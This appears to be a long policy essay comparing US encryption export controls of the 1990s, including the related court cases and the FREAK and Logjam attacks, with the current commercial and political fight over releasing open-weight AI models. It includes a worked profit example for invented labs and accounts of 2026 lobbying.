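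Karn lost in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996). The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that Congress had barred judges from reviewing whether an item belonged on the munitions list. On the free speech claim, Judge Charles Richey assumed that source code was speech. He applied a lenient test and upheld the rule because the government was trying to stop foreign targets from hiding their communications, which had nothing to do with the ideas in the code. Karn argued that foreigners could already get the same code, but Richey declined to second-guess the President on foreign policy.

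Karn appealed, but the rules changed while the case was pending. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia later recorded that the appeals court did not reach the constitutional issues, including his free speech claim. Karn let the case end in 2000, after new rules allowed what the State Department had forbidden.

Daniel Bernstein brought a broader challenge. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he had written an encryption method called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code, a paper about it and plain English instructions. The State Department first said all three needed a licence, and exempted the paper only after Bernstein sued in February 1995. Judge Marilyn Patel ruled in 1996 that source code is speech, and later that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking.

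In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld Patel's judgment by two to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas precisely, much as economists use graphs. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, they had no deadline once a case reached the President, and courts could not review their decisions. The judges stressed that their holding was narrow. They did not say that all software is expressive and expressed no opinion on binaries. Judge Thomas Nelson dissented, arguing that most people want encryption code for what it does, not to read it, so exporting it is more like conduct than speech.

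The victory did not last. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case with more judges and withdrew the opinion. The government then loosened its rules, and the court sent the case back to Patel. In 2003 Patel held that Bernstein no longer had standing to sue.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on a website to show students how computers work. The Commerce Department, which by then ran the licensing system, said four of the five programs needed a licence. It let him export a printed book chapter containing encryption code, but said an electronic copy of the book might need a licence.

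A district judge ruled in 1998 that encryption source code was too functional for First Amendment protection. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, reversed that decision, comparing source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. It also said that national security could outweigh the right to publish, and sent the case back to be reconsidered under the new export rules. The government thus avoided a final ruling on whether the Constitution allowed its controls.

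### How the controls gave way

While the lawsuits continued, the administration tried to keep some control by relaxing the limit in stages. In 1996 President Clinton moved most cryptography from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department, which handles goods with both civilian and military uses. The licensing staff moved with it, and the Justice Department joined the process. Industry had long wanted civilian status for its products, but the change did not bring the freedom that normally comes with it. The Commerce Department refused to apply its usual exemption for public software, the "published exclusion", to encryption software in electronic form, and it counted posting such software on the internet as an export.

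During 1997 and 1998 the administration also let companies export DES products fairly freely if they promised to develop "key recovery", a new name for key escrow, which by then had a bad reputation. IBM, Hewlett-Packard and other companies formed an alliance to work on the idea. Lotus, an IBM subsidiary, had already found a different compromise. The foreign version of its Notes software used 64-bit keys but gave the NSA 24 bits of each, so the agency had only 40 left to guess.

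A panel of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, concluded that wider use of cryptography would do more good than harm. Thirteen of its sixteen members held security clearances, and many had worked for the government, so critics had expected it to support the administration. Members of Congress proposed a series of bills, eventually called SAFE (Security and Freedom through Encryption), to loosen the controls. Supporters lacked the votes to override a veto, but their numbers grew. In September 1998 the administration allowed freer export of products with keys of up to 56 bits, but by then many customers had begun to expect 128.

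A year later, as a SAFE bill headed for a vote in the House of Representatives, Vice President Al Gore announced that the government would drop key length as the main test. Gore was running for president and needed support from Silicon Valley. By changing the regulations itself, the administration kept the power to change them back, which the bill would have reduced.

The new rules took effect on 14 January 2000. Companies could export retail products of any key length after a single government review. The Commerce Department kept stricter controls on sales to foreign governments and on products designed to protect large communications networks, which were the NSA's main targets. People who published encryption source code only had to notify the department, even if they required a paid licence for commercial use. However, they needed approval before granting such a licence to a foreign customer.

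Diffie and Landau attribute the change partly to open source software. Officials had designed the controls for finished products from companies they could identify and hold responsible. They had far less power over loose groups of programmers in many countries, who could add encryption to an operating system that had left the United States without it.

### What each party wanted

The NSA wanted to keep reading foreign communications. Its deputy director, William Crowell, told the court in Karn's case that the spread of cryptographic products would make it easier for foreign targets to deny the government information vital to national security. The agency also feared that open research would expose weaknesses in American codes, some of which ran on equipment from soon after the Second World War, and alert foreign governments to flaws in their own codes.

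The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) wanted to wiretap suspects in the United States, so it sought the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act. Congress passed the act in 1994, requiring telephone companies to build wiretapping into their networks. In September 1997 the FBI's director, Louis Freeh, told a Senate subcommittee that encryption products sold in the United States should also give the police access. The House Intelligence Committee rewrote a SAFE bill to require this, but the full House never voted on that version.

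The two agencies' interests diverged. Police with a court order can use individual keys held in escrow, but an intelligence agency wants to collect foreign messages in bulk without anyone noticing. As the administration relied more on arguments about criminals and terrorists, its proposals moved closer to what the police needed, and the intelligence agencies campaigned less for them.

The White House had to satisfy both agencies without damaging an industry it wanted to promote. It defended key escrow for several years, then gave way as electronic commerce grew and Congress seemed likely to act. The rest of the Defense Department had a reason to favour looser rules, because it wanted to save money by buying commercial software. If export limits discouraged companies from building in strong encryption, the armed forces would have to pay for special versions.

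Software companies wanted to sell the same product everywhere, and the Business Software Alliance, whose members included Microsoft, lobbied for the SAFE bills. RSA Data Security and a coalition of Silicon Valley software firms supported Bernstein in court. Companies were less likely to oppose the restrictions when doing so brought them no commercial benefit. Karn worked for Qualcomm, a maker of wireless technology, and notes that the company did not support his lawsuit.

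Banks needed strong encryption to transfer money, but they had less reason to fight the restrictions than software companies did, because the rules made exceptions for them. The munitions list exempted equipment built solely for banking transactions, and in 1997 the Commerce Department let banks use strong encryption with customers abroad without key recovery. Telephone companies cared most about the cost and responsibility of wiretapping. The 1994 wiretapping law authorised $500 million to help them pay for changes to their networks, and did not require them to decrypt a customer's calls unless they had supplied the encryption and held the key.

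Academics wanted to publish without asking permission, although many accepted voluntary review. The American Association of University Professors and a free speech centre filed a brief supporting Junger. The civil-liberties groups wanted ordinary people to be able to communicate privately, and they had allies across the political spectrum. In Bernstein's case, the American Civil Liberties Union and Human Rights Watch signed the same brief as the Free Congress Foundation, a conservative group, and the National Association of Manufacturers.

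### How well the record fits the prediction

Tyler was right about the intelligence agency. The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, tried for more than two decades to limit research papers, grants, standards and products. The armed forces as a whole were less united, since they also had an interest in buying strong commercial software. Tyler's forecast did not mention the police, but the FBI pushed hardest for controls inside the United States in the later 1990s.

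The forecast is less accurate for large companies. IBM, AT&T and Lotus all helped officials at times, but mainly by accepting conditions on their own products in return for approval or sales. None of them led a campaign to stop other people from publishing encryption. Much of the software industry spent the 1990s lobbying against the controls because it was losing business to them. Diffie and Landau both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company that stood to gain from looser rules, and Diffie had also supported Bernstein in court. Their account may therefore be too favourable to the industry, but the bargains over 40-bit keys and key recovery show the same conflict between companies and the government.

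These companies mostly kept their own source code secret throughout, so their opposition to the export rules was not support for open source.

The controls applied to encryption in almost any electronic form, whether open or closed source. The Ninth Circuit noted that the NSA had recommended controlling the software "solely on the basis of what it does". A closed program with 128-bit keys needed a licence just as PGP did. Anyone could export a word processor's source code, so the rules were not a general attempt to make software secret.

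Before 2000 the system was nevertheless harder on people who published their work. A company could name its customers and apply for a licence, or weaken its product to 40 bits and get quick approval. Someone who posted source code on a public website could not know who would download it, and could not weaken the code if its purpose was to explain a strong method. The 1970s episode comes closest to Tyler's description, because the secrecy orders and the proposed law would have stopped researchers from disclosing ideas even to other Americans. After January 2000 the rules favoured people who published. A volunteer who published strong encryption code only had to send a notice, while a company selling a closed product still had to submit it for review.

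## What the cryptography restrictions achieved

By the end of 2000 the United States had dropped most of its controls on encryption, and people in most countries could buy strong encryption or download it for free. Opponents of the controls usually conclude from this spread that the controls failed, but Tyler's claim in the LessWrong thread also depends on when the technology spread and who gained in the meantime. The evidence is strong on the spread, fairly good on the timing, and thin on who gained, mainly because the most likely beneficiary was an intelligence agency.

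### Strong encryption spread abroad

*Doomed to Repeat History?* (2015), by Kehl, Wilson and Bankston of New America, a Washington think tank, gives the usual account. It cites a June 1999 report from George Washington University, which counted more than 500 foreign companies making or distributing encryption products in nearly 70 countries. On average, these products were about as good as American ones.

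PGP reached other countries without a foreign company's help, even though, as Kehl and colleagues note, people had uploaded it only to American sites. Diffie and Landau write that few people in the United States complied with the rules on posting code and that most researchers ignored them.

The key lengths that officials would allow also became less safe every year as computers improved. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a group that campaigns for civil liberties online, took 56 hours to break a message encrypted with the 56-bit DES standard. Its machine cost less than $250,000 and used more than a thousand custom chips designed only to try keys. It tried roughly 90 billion keys a second, so it could have tried all 72 quadrillion possible keys in about nine days. Two months later the administration let companies export 56-bit products more freely.

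The machine showed that the encryption strength officials were willing to allow was unsafe against any government or large criminal group, which weakened the case for a compromise on key length. It has little bearing on whether the controls kept strong encryption out of foreign hands, though people often cite it as proof that the controls failed.

The controls also depended on other governments, since a customer who could not buy an American product could buy a foreign one. In 1997 the Clinton administration asked the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, to endorse key escrow, but the organisation opposed it. American negotiators had more success in 1998 with the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 33 countries coordinated their export controls. The members agreed to stop restricting mass-market encryption with keys of up to 64 bits, which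 implied that they would control anything stronger, but each country decided how to apply the agreement.

Then a report for the European Parliament described Echelon, a network that the United States and its English-speaking allies used to intercept commercial satellite traffic. According to Diffie and Landau, European governments that had disagreed about encryption now agreed that they needed protection from American eavesdropping. In June 2000 the European Union announced that it would end encryption controls among its members and close trading partners, and the United States adopted similar rules on 17 July. Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019), in *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again*, say the European decision ended the old system in practice. That decision cannot explain the main American retreat, which Gore had announced nine months earlier, but it would have made a return to strict controls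 much harder.

### How long most users waited

In the late 1990s, anyone abroad who looked for strong encryption could find it, but most people just used whatever came with their browser.

In the early 1990s engineers at Netscape invented SSL (Secure Sockets Layer), the system that encrypts traffic between a browser and a website, later succeeded by TLS. In *Attack of the week* (2015), the cryptographer Matthew Green explains that the export rules led to deliberately weak options in SSL. For RSA, the public-key method that most sites used, the limit was 512 bits. RSA keys need to be much longer than ordinary keys to be as strong, because an attacker can break one by factoring a single large number into its two primes instead of trying every possible key. Diffie and Landau equate a public key of about 650 bits with an ordinary 64-bit key, so a 512-bit RSA key was considerably weaker than a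 64-bit ordinary one.

On 22 August 1999 an international team finished factoring a 512-bit number from a public list of challenges. The project took seven months, including nearly four months of computing on about 300 PCs and workstations in six countries. Cavallar, Dodson and colleagues (2000), in *Factorization of a 512-Bit RSA Modulus*, predicted that 512-bit keys would certainly be unsafe within three years. They also wrote that keys of this size protected 95% of internet commerce, "at least outside the USA", and blamed the American export rules for this.

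The 95% figure comes from an earlier work. Daniel Bernstein, who had sued the government over his Snuffle program, gives the same percentage for all SSL connections in *The sins of the 90s* (2024), on the cr.yp.to blog. The narrower claim, about secure online shopping outside the United States, is safer because American sites could legally use longer keys. Even so, it means that most of that shopping relied on keys that a few hundred ordinary computers could break.

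Website encryption improved quickly once the rules changed. The internet research company Netcraft reports in *Most sites ready for SSL progress* that in January 2000 more than 40% of sites outside the United States offered only weak encryption. A later Netcraft survey found fewer than 40 such sites among the 20,000 busiest secure ones. Netcraft partly credits the relaxed rules, which allowed new products to include strong encryption by default. Practical attacks on the weak methods also pushed site owners to change.

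Eric Murray tested secure servers in 2000 and found 38% of them insecure, although he included servers whose only fault was an expired or self-signed certificate. His 2001 survey classed 71% of servers as strong, 5% as medium and 23% as weak, according to the lecture slides *So, what is used?*

Comparing countries gives the best evidence that the law, and not just indifference among site owners, held encryption back. Netcraft's *Crypto regulations cast long shadow*, from about 2002, put the share of secure sites with short keys at 15.1% in the United States, 13.5% in Canada, 26.5% in Britain, 31.9% in Spain and 41.1% in France. France had its own restrictions on cryptography until shortly before, so Britain and Spain are better guides to the effect of the American rules. Two years after those rules ended, their shares were still 11 and 17 percentage points above the American share. Some of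 this gap may reflect slower replacement of old equipment. Netcraft adds that browsers showed customers the same padlock whether the key was strong or weak, so site owners felt little pressure to upgrade. By then one researcher had said that he could break a 512-bit key in about six weeks with office computers.

The controls probably delayed strong encryption abroad for secure websites from the mid-1990s until a few years after 2000. Encryption by default took much longer. In *The network is hostile*, Green observes that 20 years after SSL was developed, people were still sending vast amounts of valuable data unencrypted. Bernstein cites reports that Facebook did not encrypt its users' connections in 2010, when it had half a billion users. Apple and Google did not announce encryption by default on their phones until September 2014.

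The export rules explain at most part of the slow adoption of encryption. Companies had been free to use strong encryption for more than a decade, and Diffie and Landau give commercial reasons for the delay. Secure communication requires heavy spending at the outset, but most of the benefit comes only when nearly everyone has it. The controls may have added to the delay by discouraging companies from building encryption into the software of the 1990s, but it is hard to say by how many years.

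Diffie and Landau judge that the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years. For most of that time, though, the controls were easy to maintain because ordinary businesses had little use for encryption. The real test came in the 1990s, when the controls delayed widespread use by several years but did not keep strong products off the world market.

### FREAK and Logjam

The weak options stayed in much of the world's software after the law no longer required them. In 2015 researchers announced two attacks that exploited them.

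The first, in March, was FREAK, short for "Factoring attack on RSA-EXPORT Keys". When a browser opens a secure connection, it sends the server a list of the encryption methods it accepts, and the server picks one. An attacker who controls part of the network between them can change the list to ask for export-grade RSA. A server that still supports this method replies with a temporary 512-bit key. The browser should reject this key, which it never asked for, but a bug made several browsers accept it. The attacker then factors the key and can read or alter what passes over the connection.

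*Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, by Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, reports that the factoring took several hours on ordinary hardware, and that the result stayed useful until the server generated a new temporary key, typically when it restarted. *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016) puts the cost of the factoring at about $100.

When the FREAK flaw became public on 3 March 2015, 36.7% of secure web servers with certificates that browsers trusted accepted export-grade RSA keys. Daily internet scans by Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues at the University of Michigan also put the share at more than a third. The NSA's public website was among the vulnerable ones. A week later the share was 6.5%, and by March 2016 it was 1.8%. This rapid fall suggests that hardly anyone still needed the weak option and that most operators had never switched it off.

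An attack also needed a vulnerable browser. About 18% of 1.2 million visits to a test page came from vulnerable browsers, although people who visit a site about FREAK are not a typical sample.

Logjam, which researchers disclosed in May, exploited the export version of Diffie-Hellman key exchange. In this method, the browser and the server each combine a secret number with a large prime they both know to produce a shared key. The export rules had limited the prime to 512 bits. The server signs its reply to prove that it is genuine, but the signed part does not show whether the server chose the export version or the normal one. An attacker can therefore request the export version from the server and pass the reply to the browser as a normal one. The flaw was in the design of TLS, so the attack needed no browser bug, and most popular browsers accepted primes as short as 512 bits.

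Most of the work of breaking a Diffie-Hellman exchange depends only on the prime, so an attacker can do it in advance. After a week of computing on one 512-bit prime, Adrian and colleagues could break any connection that used it in about a minute. Two primes accounted for more than 92% of the vulnerable servers. The attack, called Logjam, affected 8.4% of the secure sites among the million most popular web domains, and 3.4% of all secure servers with trusted certificates.

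The developers of Apache, a widely used web server program, added export-grade encryption with the most common of these primes in 2005, five years after the United States stopped requiring it. They presumably did this so that old browsers could still connect.

Kehl and colleagues call both vulnerabilities a direct result of splitting encryption into domestic and export grades. That is a fair account of their origin, but each attack also depended on a separate mistake, by programmers in one case and by the protocol's designers in the other. The percentages are of servers an attacker could have targeted, not of servers actually broken into. Still, officials had intended that hardly anyone but the NSA could break the short keys, and by 2015 a student with $100 could break one.

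### Who gained from the delay

The controls look more successful if their purpose was delay, as even Kehl and colleagues, who oppose them, think it was. In that case, each year that the NSA's foreign targets kept using weak encryption was a gain, even if everyone expected the controls to collapse eventually.

Opponents argued that the controls restricted the wrong people. Alan Davidson of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Congress that criminals, terrorists and rogue governments already had the strongest encryption, while law-abiding people lacked it in mass-market products. This is a good argument against the controls as a tool for the police, but a weaker one against them as a tool for the NSA because, as Diffie and Landau explain, most American interception targets other countries, many of them friendly. Officials and companies in those countries often used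 ordinary commercial products. According to Netcraft, breaking a server's RSA key could also expose past sessions, so an agency could read traffic it had recorded earlier.

No agency has published an estimate of what this was worth. Bernstein quotes indirect evidence from a 2010 presentation by GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA. It described a decade of aggressive NSA work to break common internet encryption, and stated that "vast amounts of encrypted Internet data", which the agencies had until then discarded, could now be used. If the agencies had been discarding that much, the spread of strong encryption after the controls ended had caused them a real loss. The presentation also indicates that they recovered part of that loss by other means.

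Adrian and colleagues suggest one way the NSA may have decrypted traffic. The shortcut behind Logjam also works on 1024-bit primes, at far greater cost. They estimated that hardware costing hundreds of millions of dollars could do the advance work for one prime in a year. The US budget for signals intelligence was $10.5 billion in 2012. Doing this work for a single well-chosen prime would make it possible to decrypt traffic on about two thirds of virtual private networks, the encrypted links that companies use between offices. Leaked NSA documents describe a system for decrypting this traffic that was meant to recover 100,000 keys an hour. The researchers think the system fits their theory but accept that the agency may have used another method.

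The delay was probably less useful against terrorists. Encryption hides what people say but usually not whom they contact, and Diffie and Landau think that tracing contacts has helped more against terrorism than listening to calls. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls on encryption, but he found no support in Congress or the Bush administration and dropped the idea within weeks.

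American software companies also had early access to strong encryption, but the delay mostly hurt them. The Economic Strategy Institute, a research group, projected in 1998 that the controls would cost the United States between $35 billion and $95 billion over five years. The wide range reflects the estimate's uncertainty, and the government dropped most of the rules before the five years ended. The institute also said that the controls had "no discernible impact on national security", which is hard to reconcile with the evidence on weak keys abroad. RSA Data Security did gain from its 1992 deal over 40-bit keys, and Bernstein presumes that the NSA was happy to strengthen the market position of encryption it could break. Tyler's claim about early access therefore applies much better to the NSA than to the software industry.

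The most thorough official attempt to weigh these interests was the National Research Council's 1996 report, which ran to more than 700 pages. Its panel judged that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. It found that the export rules were hampering the use of strong encryption inside the United States, and recommended letting companies export DES products easily. It opposed any law against making, selling or using encryption at home, partly because people could get round a ban in many ways and partly because a ban would raise free speech problems. The panel, most of whose members had security clearances, also concluded that the public could debate the issue reasonably without secret information, although officials often said otherwise.

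Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, doubts that the eventual retreat from the restrictions was much of a victory for the public. In a 2024 talk she called 1999 a win in a narrow sense, but argued that the dispute's legacy was to "trade privacy for encryption". In her view, online commerce and corporate databases needed strong encryption to grow as they did, and their growth brought mass surveillance by companies.

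Bernstein disagrees, mainly because of the order of events. Amazon's revenue grew from about $16 million in 1996 to $1.64 billion in 1999, while the controls were in force. Credit agencies and marketing firms were already compiling files on consumers in the 1960s, and Facebook became dominant without encrypting its connections. His figures also weaken a claim by Kehl and colleagues, who are on his side of the argument. They say that ending the controls helped jump-start the internet economy, but Amazon's revenue was already more than doubling every year.

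Whittaker could reply that shoppers might have lost confidence if 512-bit keys had remained the limit until anyone could break one for $100. Bernstein thinks this unlikely, because online commerce has survived decades of viruses, ransomware and other security failures. He believes the controls made customers easier to attack without reducing how much they bought.

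## Which companies favour closed AI

In the 1990s the large American software companies kept their own code secret but fought the government's limits on encryption, because the limits reduced their foreign sales. Companies divide over AI for similar commercial reasons. A few earn most of their income by charging for access to a model, and they lose money if an equally good one is free. Many more sell chips, cloud computing or software, and customers buy more of these when models are cheap.

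### What publishing a model does to a company's income

Training a leading model costs a great deal upfront, but answering each request costs only the computing time. A company that sells access recovers the training cost by charging more than the computing cost of each request. If it publishes the weights, hosting companies that paid nothing for the training can run the same model and will undercut one another until the price is close to the computing cost. According to Fortune (2025), most leading laboratories keep their models private because they fear that rivals will copy and cheapen the technology.

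Some customers leave closed models for cheaper open ones. Lindy, a start-up that makes an AI assistant, replaced Anthropic's closed Claude Sonnet with an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to save money, according to the Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI*.

Cheaper AI models also help companies that sell complements, products that sell better when another product is cheap. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, is the clearest case, because every answer from a model takes computing. Where that computing happens also matters to Nvidia. Google and Amazon design their own chips and can run closed models on them. Companies that download weights tend to run them on their own servers or with regional cloud providers, which have no such chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026). Nvidia's chief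 executive, Jensen Huang, said early in 2026 that open models produced one in four tokens, the word fragments in which models write.

A laboratory whose model is second best has a reason to release it openly. Few customers will pay full price for it or open an account with a supplier they have never heard of. If the model is free to download, programmers try it, build tools around it and make its developer known.

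### Three invented companies

Suppose customers buy AI work in standard units, each of which costs $4 in computing. The leading seller charges $10 a unit for access to the best model and sells 100 million units a year, so it makes $600 million before training costs. If it published its weights, hosting companies would offer the same model for $5. If that price raised total demand to 160 million units, and the leader matched it and kept half the sales, the leader would earn $1 on each of 80 million units, or $80 million. Publishing would pay only if it added more than $520 million a year in profit from other sources.

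The trailing lab has a slightly worse model. If it keeps the model closed and charges $5 a unit, it sells 5 million units and makes a profit of $5 million. If it publishes the weights, hosting companies reach customers the lab could not, and total use rises to 40 million units. The lab hosts a tenth of those itself, for a profit of $4 million, and charges hosting companies a licence fee of 25 cents a unit on the other 36 million, which brings in $9 million. It makes $13 million in total.

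If half of those 40 million units would otherwise have gone to the leader, its profit falls from $600 million to $480 million. It would therefore gain $120 million a year from a law that stopped the trailing lab from publishing its weights, even though the law would not affect the leader's own weights.

The chip maker earns $2 on each unit that runs on its chips, and the leader runs half its units on chips of its own. While the trailing lab's model is closed, the chip maker supplies 50 million of the leader's units and all 5 million of the trailing lab's, and makes $110 million. Once the trailing lab publishes its model, the chip maker supplies 40 million of the leader's units and all 40 million open ones, and makes $160 million. The chip maker could therefore spend up to $50 million a year to ensure that such models are published, even if it had to train one itself and give it away. Nvidia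 gives models away, including the 550-billion-weight Nemotron 3 Ultra, which it released in June 2026.

If the trailing lab catches up with the leader, it would do better to keep its model closed than to publish it. The two labs might split the market at $8 a unit, which would give the lab $4 on each of 50 million units, or $200 million. Publishing would bring in at most $52 million, even if customers did all 160 million units of work on its model.

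| Company and decision | Profit if the weights stay closed | Profit if the lab or leader publishes them | Better for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, about its own model | $600 million | $80 million | Closed |
| Leader, about the trailing lab's model | $600 million | $480 million | Closed |
| Trailing lab, about its own model | $5 million | $13 million | Open |
| Trailing lab after catching up | $200 million | $52 million at most | Closed |
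| Chip maker, about the trailing lab's model | $110 million | $160 million | Open |

Liability can reverse these choices. Suppose accidents and misuse lead to claims that average 50 cents a unit. The leader pays $50 million and stays very profitable. If the law holds a developer responsible for every copy of its model, the trailing lab owes $20 million on 40 million units, more than it earns, so it will not publish. If the law instead holds whoever runs the model responsible, the lab owes $2 million for the units it hosts, so it still publishes. A liability rule could therefore end open release without directly restricting it. A closed developer can also reduce the claims against it by closing abusive accounts.

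### OpenAI and Meta

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. In its founding announcement, it said it was free from financial obligations, would strongly encourage its researchers to publish, and would share any patents with the world. By 2019 it had set up a profit-making arm and taken $1 billion from Microsoft. In 2020 it offered its GPT-3 model only as a paid service. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, it withheld the model's size and training method, citing competition and safety.

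OpenAI became less open once it had something to sell, but doubts about openness inside the company are older than its sales. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and its chief scientist, wrote to Elon Musk that it would make sense to become less open as the company got closer to building AI, and Musk agreed. In 2023, when OpenAI was already selling access, Sutskever called its earlier open releases "wrong" and predicted that everyone would soon see that opening AI was unwise, according to Fortune (2023). Both his belief and the company's income favoured closed release, so it is unclear from OpenAI's conduct which mattered more.

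OpenAI has since moved partway back towards open release because of competition. In January 2025, after DeepSeek published a strong reasoning model, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open source. That August it released the weights of gpt-oss. The model is smaller than the ones OpenAI sells, and a leading company loses little by giving away a model that does not compete with its best one.

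Meta, which earns its money from advertising, at first favoured open release. In 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that releasing the Llama models did not undercut Meta's revenue the way it would for companies selling closed models. Llama 4's poor reception in 2025 forced a change of strategy, according to Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*. Meta hired a costly new research team and prioritised models it could keep proprietary and charge for, according to The Star's *Five takeaways from Zuckerberg’s 6,500-word manifesto on AI* (2026). Zuckerberg also wrote in July 2025 that Meta would have to be careful about what it opened because of the risks of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

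The invented trailing lab would have done the opposite and released its models openly when it fell behind. Meta could try the leader's business because advertising paid for the attempt. So income from elsewhere lets a company choose whether to release its models openly, but doesn't always lead it to do so. In 2025 Meta wanted a new source of revenue.

Meta returned to open weights on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a family of models small enough to run on a laptop. Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay the same day, *The Future is for Everyone*, which objected to the idea that safety requires "an extreme concentration of power" (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). According to Business Standard, he also opposed restricting access to foreign open models and complained that American laboratories face more limits on training data than foreign ones do.

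On 15 October Meta kept its promise to release the weights of the stronger Muse Spark. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the model has 816 billion weights, about 42 billion of them active at a time, and runs on two high-end Apple desktop computers. The licence has "limited commercial terms" under which many developers pay nothing, so Meta can still charge the rest. Meta also sells hosted access to its models, and its plans now include both open models and hosted access.

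### Chinese laboratories and Alibaba's reversal

Chinese laboratories publish most of the strongest open-weight models. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of one of them, DeepSeek, told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr in 2024 that a closed model gives only a temporary advantage and that a company's lasting strength is its staff. He said that publishing earns a company respect and attracts talented people, and that openness is more a matter of culture than commerce. His reasons fit a laboratory that needs to be noticed and has little to lose by sharing.

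Other reasons are easier to infer than to document. American limits on chip sales leave Chinese companies with less computing to serve customers abroad, and publishing the weights lets foreign hosting companies serve those customers instead. Many foreign businesses would also hesitate to send their data to a server in China but will run a Chinese model on their own machines. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3.1 Pro requires large hosting companies to sign an agreement, an arrangement much like the 25-cent fee in the example.

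Alibaba has mixed the two approaches for longer. Since 2024 it has published many of its Qwen models but sold its largest, the Max models, only as a hosted service, according to Wallstreetcn's *2.4T参数，Qwen 3.8模型开源，国产超大模型架构走向趋同*. The exception is Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion weights. The Decoder's *Alibaba’s open-weight Qwen3.8-Max takes on long-horizon AI tasks* (2026) called it the first Max model whose weights would be public, and Alibaba released them on 13 August 2026.

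The exception ended three months later, when Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max as a hosted service only. According to TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released*, the model was released on 16 November at $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, and Alibaba promised smaller open models from the same series without naming a date.

Neither TecAdmin nor The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* gives a reason from Alibaba for keeping the model closed. A commercial reason is plausible, because the model had caught up with competitors and customers might pay for it. It scored 75.7 on DeepSWE, a coding test, against 75.5 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 74.2 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

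Security may also have influenced Alibaba's decision to keep the model closed. The Straits Times reports that Alibaba strengthened the model's safeguards after incidents that raised fears about open weights. Moonshot AI had the same worry, but it removed hacking material from its training data and published the weights. Unlike Moonshot AI, Alibaba has a large cloud business through which it can sell a closed model.

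### The reports of lobbying in July 2026

Moonshot AI's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 turned these commercial differences into a political dispute. The model rivalled the best American ones, and anyone could download it. Around 20 July, Axios reported that parts of the Trump administration were again considering ways to keep Chinese open models out of the United States.

Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* cites unnamed people close to the administration, who described several earlier plans from 2025. These included trade restrictions on Chinese laboratories, an official warning about using their models, and a rule that American companies could host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach. Officials who feared stifling innovation stopped all of these plans. The hosting rule would have had roughly the same effect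 as the liability rule in the example, except that it would have deterred hosts instead of developers.

One of these people alleged that leading AI labs "or their allies" approached the administration every three to five months with an idea to ban open-source models. This person did not name a company, and an ally could be a think tank or investor acting on its own. Neither the White House nor the Commerce Department responded to Axios.

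Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that the two companies were warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models. They were not asking for a ban, so the headline went further than the article. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that progress in Chinese open models was "not an argument against openness" and called for a national framework to evaluate new models quickly. OpenAI had also warned about distillation. The company did not explain how open release would fit into its proposed framework.

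On 19 July, David Sacks, an investor and outside adviser to the White House, wrote that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". In the passages Axios quoted, he cited no document or meeting as proof.

On 23 July OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he had taken no part in talks with the administration about banning Chinese open models, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*. He spoke only for himself and did not rule out approaches by colleagues or paid lobbyists. The public record shows that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted Washington to worry about powerful open models and to act against distillation. Only anonymous accounts support the claim that labs asked for a ban, and they do not name either company.

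### The letter and the companies that signed it

Smaller companies were the first to object to restricting foreign models. On 22 July, more than 200 start-ups, organised as the Little Tech Association, wrote to the president's science adviser and the commerce secretary that such restrictions could weaken American start-ups and create a monopoly among AI giants, according to The Indian Express's *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*.

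Two days later, 25 companies and organisations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026). Microsoft coordinated it, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The signatories compared open weights to open-source software, which now underlies most of the internet and many military systems. They argued that open weights let a hospital or small firm use advanced AI without training a model or paying top prices for simple tasks. They said customers could also keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier.

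The signatories admitted that a developer loses control of weights after release, and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they argued against prohibition because defenders against hackers need models as capable as the attackers'. They added that outsiders cannot see when a closed model fails, and that a few closed models would become single points of failure. They asked the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, to pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. On distillation, they wanted narrow legal remedies against unlawful copying and no broad limits on the technique.

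The argument about price and dependence is strong, and the conduct of companies such as Lindy supports it. The comparison with open-source software is weaker on safety, because programmers fix faults in that software by reading the code, and nobody can read weights that way. The letter's signatories also did not say how dangerous a model would have to be before restricting it was no longer premature, which made the letter easy to sign.

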